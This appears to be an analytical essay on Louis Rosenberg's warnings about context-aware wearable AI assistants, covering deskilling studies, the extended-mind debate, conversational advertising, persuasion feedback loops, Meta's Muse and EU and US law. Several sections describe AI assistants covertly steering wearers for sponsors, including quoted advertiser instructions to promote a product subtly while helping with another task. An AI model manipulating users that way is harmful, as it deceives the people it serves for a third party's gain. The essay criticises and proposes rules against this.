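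Surrender was also more common among people who trusted AI more, and less common among people who scored higher on reasoning ability or who enjoy thinking problems through. This is some evidence against Rosenberg's suggestion, often made by writing "we", that everyone will defer, though the people most eager to buy an AI assistant probably also trust it most.

Participants got the chatbot's answers only when they asked for them. They didn't consult it on nearly half of the questions, when a wearable assistant might have given them its answer anyway. Shaw expects reliance to grow as AI moves beyond phones and computers. But the people who didn't ask may have been the most confident in their own answers, in which case unrequested advice would sway them less.

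The rise in confidence fits poorly with another of Rosenberg's predictions, that augmented mentality could make people feel "smaller, less confident, and less consequential". Memoro's users also felt more confident with the device than without it. But Rosenberg expects the assistant to feel like a superpower at first and to demoralize people later, when they realize that the voice in their ears is smarter than the one in their heads. Both studies also measured how sure people were of particular answers, not how they felt about themselves. Testing his prediction would take months of use.

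### Losing a skill

Several studies have measured how well people perform without AI after using it. Imperial College London's *The Humanity Stat* describes a 2025 trial in which André Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study with ChatGPT or by traditional methods. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored 57.5 per cent and the others 68.5 per cent.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar gap among working programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published in January 2026. They had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz without it, compared with 67 per cent for those who had coded by hand. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations tended to do much better than those who let the AI write the code. The researchers didn't assign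 these habits, so the people who asked for explanations may already have been better learners. The pattern is still relevant to an assistant that volunteers solutions, because it would make accepting a solution easier than asking for an explanation.

The best-known study is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab released in 2025. They asked 54 people to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and recorded their brain activity with EEG. Over three sessions, activity in different brain regions was most closely linked in people who wrote unaided and least in ChatGPT users. The ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes later.

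Only 18 people came back for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker links between brain regions than the unaided writers had reached by their third essay. Practice explains this difference at least as well as harm from ChatGPT, the explanation in headlines, because the former ChatGPT users were writing their first unaided essay and the other group had already written three. Weaker links during a task also don't mean a weaker brain, since someone using a calculator presumably shows less brain activity than someone doing long division.

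These studies mainly concern people learning less, while Rosenberg worries about adults losing abilities they already have. A study of colonoscopies is closer to his concern. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark suspected growths on the live video. Before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent.

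This study comes closest to testing an aid that gives advice without being asked, because the system marks whatever it detects while the doctor is still looking. The doctors may have searched less hard because they had got used to being prompted. But the researchers compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The study also can't show whether the doctors would have recovered after a few weeks without the AI.

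There is less evidence about thinking in general. Imperial College London also cites a study of 666 people by Michael Gerlich, in which frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking. However, people who find critical thinking hard may turn to AI more. MIT News' *Are we outsourcing our thinking to AI* describes a new book in which MIT professor Eric So argues that chatbots can cause "cognitive atrophy". But Fast Company Middle East cites a perspective article in *Nature Human Behaviour* that found no clear evidence of broad, lasting damage from digital technology. Both can be right, since a person can get worse at finding adenomas or remembering course material without getting worse at thinking in general.

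Most of this research used chatbots on screens, and none of it used a wearable device. Applying it to glasses and earbuds means assuming that people treat a whispered suggestion much as they treat a typed answer.

### Notebooks, books and unrequested advice

People have long worried about letting others think for them. Lenz (2026), in *Cognitive offloading*, quotes Schopenhauer's complaint that "when we read, someone else is thinking for us". Lenz, a philosopher, disagrees that reading is passive, but he takes the worry about AI and lost skills seriously and doesn't think it is enough to reply that people coped with earlier aids. Evan Risko, a psychologist who studies how people use external aids for mental work, gives one reason in Time (2026): AI is starting to creep into "the things we thought were cognitively ours". His wording is very close to Rosenberg's phrase about identity.

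In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers questioned where the mind ends. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address in his notebook, as someone else would search their memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. They added, more tentatively, that he wrote the information down because he had already accepted it. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applies the same view to AI and writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems".

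A worn assistant would satisfy the first three conditions better than a notebook. But Clark and Chalmers treat trusting it without a second thought as a sign of a healthy partnership, while Rosenberg calls this blind deference and considers it the harm. The assistant speaking first doesn't settle the matter, because ordinary memories also come to mind unasked. The fourth condition is more useful. When Memoro's second version reminded users of their commitments, it repeated something they had already accepted. But the man who hears the jewellery advice has had no earlier chance to accept or reject it. The extended mind argument therefore answers Rosenberg's concern for reminders, but not for advice. It also makes dependence look more serious, since on this view taking away Otto's notebook is a kind of injury.

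*Outsourcing thinking* (2026) discusses the writer Andy Masley's objection to the idea that there is "a fixed amount of thinking to do", so that whatever people give to a chatbot leaves less for them. Masley calls this idea the lump of cognition fallacy, after the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains only so much work. He points out that thinking often leads to more things to think about. A driver who leaves the route to the GPS can think about the meeting ahead.

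This is a good answer to the claim that delegation as such makes people think less. It works less well when the assistant speaks unasked, because the assistant may offer advice about the meeting too. Masley's driver decides what to hand over and what to do with the time, but Rosenberg's wearer would have to keep turning down help to have anything left to think about, while believing that the help is better than his own ideas.

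The head of Even Realities, a maker of smart glasses, claims that glasses keep people more present than phones do. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for someone who would otherwise look down at a screen in the middle of a conversation. However, his claim is about attention, while Rosenberg worries about who does the reasoning, and a man can look his wife in the eye while repeating a sentence from his earbud.

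An assistant that waited for a question would address much of Rosenberg's objection, because the wearer would have to notice the problem first and could try to solve it alone. But the wearer would no longer get help without asking, which is the feature Rosenberg expects to make these devices feel like an ability and the one half of Memoro's testers liked best.

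## Who controls the assistant

The company that runs an assistant chooses whether, by default, it waits for a question or speaks first. In the essay where he calls the assistant a prosthetic, written in January for a project at Elon University, Rosenberg asks who is steering a person who wears one. It could be the wearer, the AI or the company that deployed the AI, and he thinks it may be "a blurry mix". He treats the wearer and the assistant as a single system because the assistant's advice shapes what the wearer does next. An outsider who sees the wearer buy a car can't tell whether the decision came from the wearer or the assistant.

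That influence doesn't separate prosthetics from tools as cleanly as Rosenberg suggests. A bathroom scale also gives its owner information that changes what the owner does next. People don't ask who is steering the owner, because the scale's maker earns nothing from what the owner eats. The argument depends mostly on the conflict of interest, which is harder to notice when the device is so close to the user.

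People who call AI "just a tool" usually add that its risks depend on how someone uses it, which makes the user responsible for preventing harm. Rosenberg calls this naive. Wearers can't guard against influence if they don't know when it is happening, and an assistant that has given them accurate reminders all week sounds the same when it is promoting a sponsor's interests.

Rosenberg gives the example of a car dealer's website in a 2024 Voices of VR interview, *“Our Next Reality” Book Debates Future of XR + AI*. People who fill in a form on the site know that the dealer is collecting information and may hold some back, but they are likely to say much more when chatting with a friendly avatar. *The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) had already listed fooling people into revealing sensitive data as a danger of such agents, alongside sales and misinformation.

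On a 2025 conference panel, which Kent Bye published as *Socratic Debate on Future of AI & XR from AWE 2025 Panel*, Rosenberg said that the push for safe systems would come "from the bottom up". He still wants the public to put pressure on companies and politicians, which is more realistic than asking people to be wary of their earbuds all day.

### The proposals

In VentureBeat's *Like it or not, AI is learning how to influence you*, Rosenberg says he dislikes overly aggressive regulation and wants "smart, narrow restrictions". His essays and his chapter on manipulation contain these proposals:

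| Proposal | Harm it targets |
|---|---|
| No advertising business model for AI glasses | Companies that earn more when their users are easier to steer |
| A ban on feedback loops that optimize persuasion, with opt-in exceptions for medicine, health and education | An assistant that keeps adjusting its pitch to the wearer's reactions |
| Disclosure whenever an AI speaks for a third party, or a complete ban on conversational advertising | Paid promotion that sounds like ordinary help |
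| A distinct look for virtual products and virtual salespeople | Advertisements that pass for real objects or people, like the couple in the coffeehouse |
| No storage of data on location and behaviour | Profiles of what has worked on the wearer before |
| Limits on emotional data, and notice when a device collects it | Sales tactics based on the wearer's face, voice or pulse |
| A ban on copying the user's own face, voice or mannerisms | Trust that the AI gains by resembling the user |

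The proposals would not affect most of AI, but would come close to prohibiting the sale of advertising through an assistant.

### A patent application from 2005

The references in Rosenberg's chapter include a US patent application on conversational advertising but don't name its inventor, who was Rosenberg himself. He filed a provisional version in June 2005 and the full application in March 2006. The patent office published it that December, with his company Outland Research as the owner.

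*Methods and Apparatus for Conversational Advertising* (Rosenberg, 2006) addresses the problem of people skipping commercials or leaving the room. Rosenberg's solution was an automated agent that talks with people about a product and rewards them for taking part, for example with free media. The system estimates how engaged they are from their answers, facial expressions, gestures and how long they stay.

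Much of what Rosenberg now warns about is already there. The agent draws on a profile that can include a person's income, politics, medical conditions and intelligence level. In Florida it promotes a car for its air conditioning, and in Canada it promotes the same car for its handling in snow. It speaks to an elderly man from rural Texas in a slow Texan voice, and to a young woman in New York in a fast local one. If a certain accent or "conversing strategy" keeps someone talking, the system records that and uses the same approach more often.

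The application also differs from the coffeehouse in that the user is paid for listening rather than for buying, and can leave the conversation. So Rosenberg once designed a fairly open version of conversational advertising, which a disclosure rule could allow but a complete ban would not. The application doesn't make his warnings wrong, but it shows that he knows the technique from the seller's side, and his chapter would have been more candid if he had told readers this.

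### Who pays

In his autumn 2024 Big Think essay, Rosenberg hoped that companies would compete on "how magical they make our life" and not on how well they influence people. Charging users directly, the obvious alternative to advertising, doesn't guarantee this. In the January essay, he predicts that companies will sell the assistants for "a low monthly fee", but still warns that sponsors may be paying to steer them.

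Companies already charge users and sell advertising. In January 2026, OpenAI announced advertising for both the free version of ChatGPT and Go, its cheapest paid plan. Meta charges for its glasses, but it announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements they see on its apps. The change took effect that December outside the EU, Britain and South Korea, and TechCrunch reported that it extended to the AI features of the Ray-Ban glasses. Meta said it would not base advertisements on conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Google has shown advertisements in its AI search summaries since 2024, and it sells subscriptions to more capable versions of its Gemini assistant. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as companies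 expanding AI advertising.

Rosenberg answered the objection about subscriptions on the 2025 panel. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote *Our Next Reality* (2024) with him, argued for moving away from advertising because it "means somebody else is controlling what's coming to you". Rosenberg replied that the real currency is influence, "regardless of the monetary model below it". A government that wants to spread propaganda doesn't need to buy an advertisement. This is a good reason to regulate what the assistant does as well as how its maker earns money, and it suggests that his proposal about the business model is the least important.

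The companies argue that advertising lets people use AI without paying for it, and OpenAI presented its plan as a way to widen access. In his patent application, Rosenberg made the same case for broadcasting, where sponsors pay and people get "free access to desirable content". His forecast that people without an assistant will be at a disadvantage strengthens this argument, because subscriptions would put that disadvantage on those who can't afford them. But advertising would also be unfair, because poorer users would get sponsored advice that richer users could pay to avoid. Rosenberg's January essay doesn't offer a solution, though a publicly funded basic assistant would be one.

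OpenAI also promised to label its advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them affect those answers. Such advertisements are much milder than the sales talk in the coffeehouse, but they depend on a screen, where they can appear below the answer. An earbud has no screen, so a spoken advertisement has to interrupt the conversation or become part of it.

### Separating help from persuasion

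Rosenberg's most frequent proposal is a ban on feedback loops, and some versions of it are better than others. In *Worried About AI?*, he wanted to stop AI systems from using people's "verbal and emotional reactions" to target them for persuasion. Read literally, this would stop a sales chatbot from answering a customer who says the car is too expensive.

The January version is more careful and bars an agent from using a loop to talk people into anything they did not explicitly ask for help with. Even when they did ask, it allows the loop only in medicine, health and education, and only if they opt in case by case.

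The first condition sets a fairly workable limit. A GPS that finds a new route after a missed turn is adapting to the driver, but the driver chose the destination. The assistant outside the jewellery shop could remind the man of his anniversary, because one reminder isn't a loop. If he kept walking and it tried a more sentimental argument because he had looked guilty, it would break the rule.

The list of exceptions, which covers medicine, health and education, works less well. It leaves out some advice that serves goals the wearer chose, such as help saving for a house or the workplace nudges from Mirai, the prototype that speaks in a clone of its wearer's voice. Yet it might include a diet coach run by a company that sells diet products. The exceptions would work better if they depended on who chose the goal and who profits from it, rather than on the subject of the advice.

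Enforcement would be even harder, because a company can give an assistant the goal of influencing users without writing that goal down. If the company tests several versions and keeps the one that generates the most sales, it has selected for persuasion, even if it only instructs the assistant to be helpful. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Persuasion Pipeline* describes generative AI as allowing "continuous optimization of persuasion itself". An inspector would therefore need to see what the company measures and rewards, which companies rarely show to outsiders.

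### Labels, and advice with nothing to label

Disclosure is easier to enforce, but it may have little effect. In the bookshop experiment, warnings and "Sponsored" labels barely reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored title. Rosenberg calls disclosure a requirement for all agents and adds that a ban on conversational advertising would be "even better", so he seems to regard disclosure as a minimum.

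*Advertising is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster* (Barcay, 2025) gives an example that is difficult for both remedies. A 22-year-old asks a chatbot how to impress in a first job interview, and it tells her to think about her clothes first. This could be sound advice, but the company might also have an incentive to steer such conversations towards clothing, because fashion retailers bring in more advertising money than career counsellors do. The answer names no brand and no sponsor paid for it, so there is nothing to label.

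Tang and Shin suggest that users watch for advertising labels, brand mentions and changes of tone. None of these would help the woman in Barcay's example. Tang's slides *Ads That Talk Back*, hosted by the US Federal Trade Commission, show instructions that an advertiser might give a chatbot, such as to advertise the iPhone 14 to "John, age 32", and to do so subtly while helping him with a different task. A rule against sponsored speech would at least cover instructions like these.

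Rosenberg's disclosure rule also applies only to third parties. A company that steers people towards its own shop, app or payment service has no outside sponsor to disclose. The ban on loops would cover some of this steering, which is another reason to think the ban matters more than the rules on advertising.

### What the assistant may remember

In his chapter, Rosenberg argues that platforms have to monitor location and behaviour for the devices to work, but "do not need to retain this data and should not be allowed to". A ban on retention would make it much harder for platforms to learn a wearer's weaknesses over months, but it would also rule out a lot of what he promises. Memoro can remind people what they said last week only because it stores what they said. Rosenberg's VentureBeat essay *Agents of manipulation* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman predicting that people will want an agent that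 knows "every email, every conversation I've ever had".

Graylin disagrees with Rosenberg most on this point. In the 2024 interview, when he was a vice-president at the headset maker HTC, he said he wanted his AI glasses to see and hear as much as possible at all times so they could give him better advice. He thinks people lost most of their privacy years ago and don't act as if they miss it, since they will hand over an email address for a trinket. When Bye raised the privacy of bystanders, Graylin suggested a universal ID through which people could consent in advance to certain uses of their data. He also described a university system that records the person the wearer is talking to and blocks out other voices.

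People who trade an email address for a trinket may not understand what they are giving up, so their behaviour is poor evidence that they don't care. But Graylin is right that an assistant with no memory would be much less useful. A better rule would let the assistant remember things for the wearer and forbid the company from using those memories for anything else.

Control of the assistant depends partly on who runs the system. Rosenberg and Graylin would both prefer a decentralized system, but Rosenberg doubts that companies will give up closed platforms that make them money. He is more hopeful about augmented reality, because people on the same street will expect to see the same things whichever glasses they wear, just as an Android phone can call an iPhone. Graylin expects open systems to prevail more generally, as they did with email. Open standards would make it easier for wearers to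 switch companies, but they could still end up with one that sells influence over its users.

### Muse

Meta's Muse, a personal agent for adults launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, is a useful test of these ideas. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as "secure, private" and says it "proactively" suggests ideas. Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) says it can fill in forms, book travel and negotiate for its user, and that it "advances the work on its own" once given a goal. At launch, people messaged it through its own app or WhatsApp, so it fell short of a context-aware assistant. But Meta also makes the best-known AI glasses, so it could easily combine the two.

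Each Muse agent runs with its user's data on a dedicated virtual machine, a computer simulated in software and kept apart from others. Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, calls the emphasis on privacy a major shift for a company built on the extensive use of customer data. The separation should make it harder for outsiders or other users to access the data, but it doesn't by itself limit what Meta may do with the data, which is the concern of Rosenberg's proposals.

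Walsh (2026) writes in *Meta's Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network* that Meta trains its AI on people's interactions with Muse by default. He also cites a Time report on internal instructions that, in his words, show Muse "analysing how to influence individual behaviour". This resembles Rosenberg's loop, but Walsh is hostile to Meta and describes the instructions second-hand. An agent that negotiates for its user also has to consider how to influence the other side. Instructions about influencing the user would be much more worrying.

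Muse also affects people who never signed up. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that its memory could draw on information about friends, relatives and contacts among Meta's 3.9 billion users. Rosenberg's proposals mostly protect the person using the device. Only the limit on stored data would do much to protect other people, and a user who opts in can't consent for them.

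### What the law already forbids

In *Worried About AI?*, Rosenberg complained that the EU's AI Act deals with these dangers only "peripherally" and doesn't mention conversational AI. Article 5 of the Act does ban manipulation, and the ban has applied since February 2025. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

To use the ban, a regulator must show that the AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. This must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The regulator doesn't need to prove that the company intended the harm.

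The simulated couple in the coffeehouse would probably meet the first condition, since the man believes they are real customers. The harm condition is harder to meet. An unsuitable car might count as significant financial harm, but a can of soup or a one-dollar book would not. The Act's preamble recognizes harm that builds up over time, which could eventually cover an assistant that pushes a wearer into hundreds of small purchases. It also states that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. The ban therefore covers the worst cases, while Rosenberg wants to forbid the method whether or not anyone can prove harm.

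Other parts of EU law are closer to his list. The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, it requires organizations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. EU consumer law treats hiding the commercial purpose of a message as an unfair practice. A company that delivered sponsored advice through an earbud without disclosing the sponsorship could therefore be breaking the law even if nobody suffered significant harm.

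The United States relies more on general consumer law. At the 2025 panel, Bye cited a proposal by Republicans in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation as a reason to doubt that new rules would come. A few weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a version of the moratorium, which left states free to act but added no federal rules. Since 2019, California has barred companies from using a bot to sell something or influence a vote while hiding that it is a bot. This does little for people who know that the voice in their ear is an AI, and who may argue with it less for that reason.

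The Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, is more useful. Under the commission's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Secretly sponsored advice would probably fail that test, and the commission wouldn't have to show that a feedback loop existed. But if the assistant disclosed its sponsor and then adjusted every sentence to the wearer's pulse, the practice would be much harder to call deceptive. The commission would have to argue that it was unfair, which requires showing substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid.
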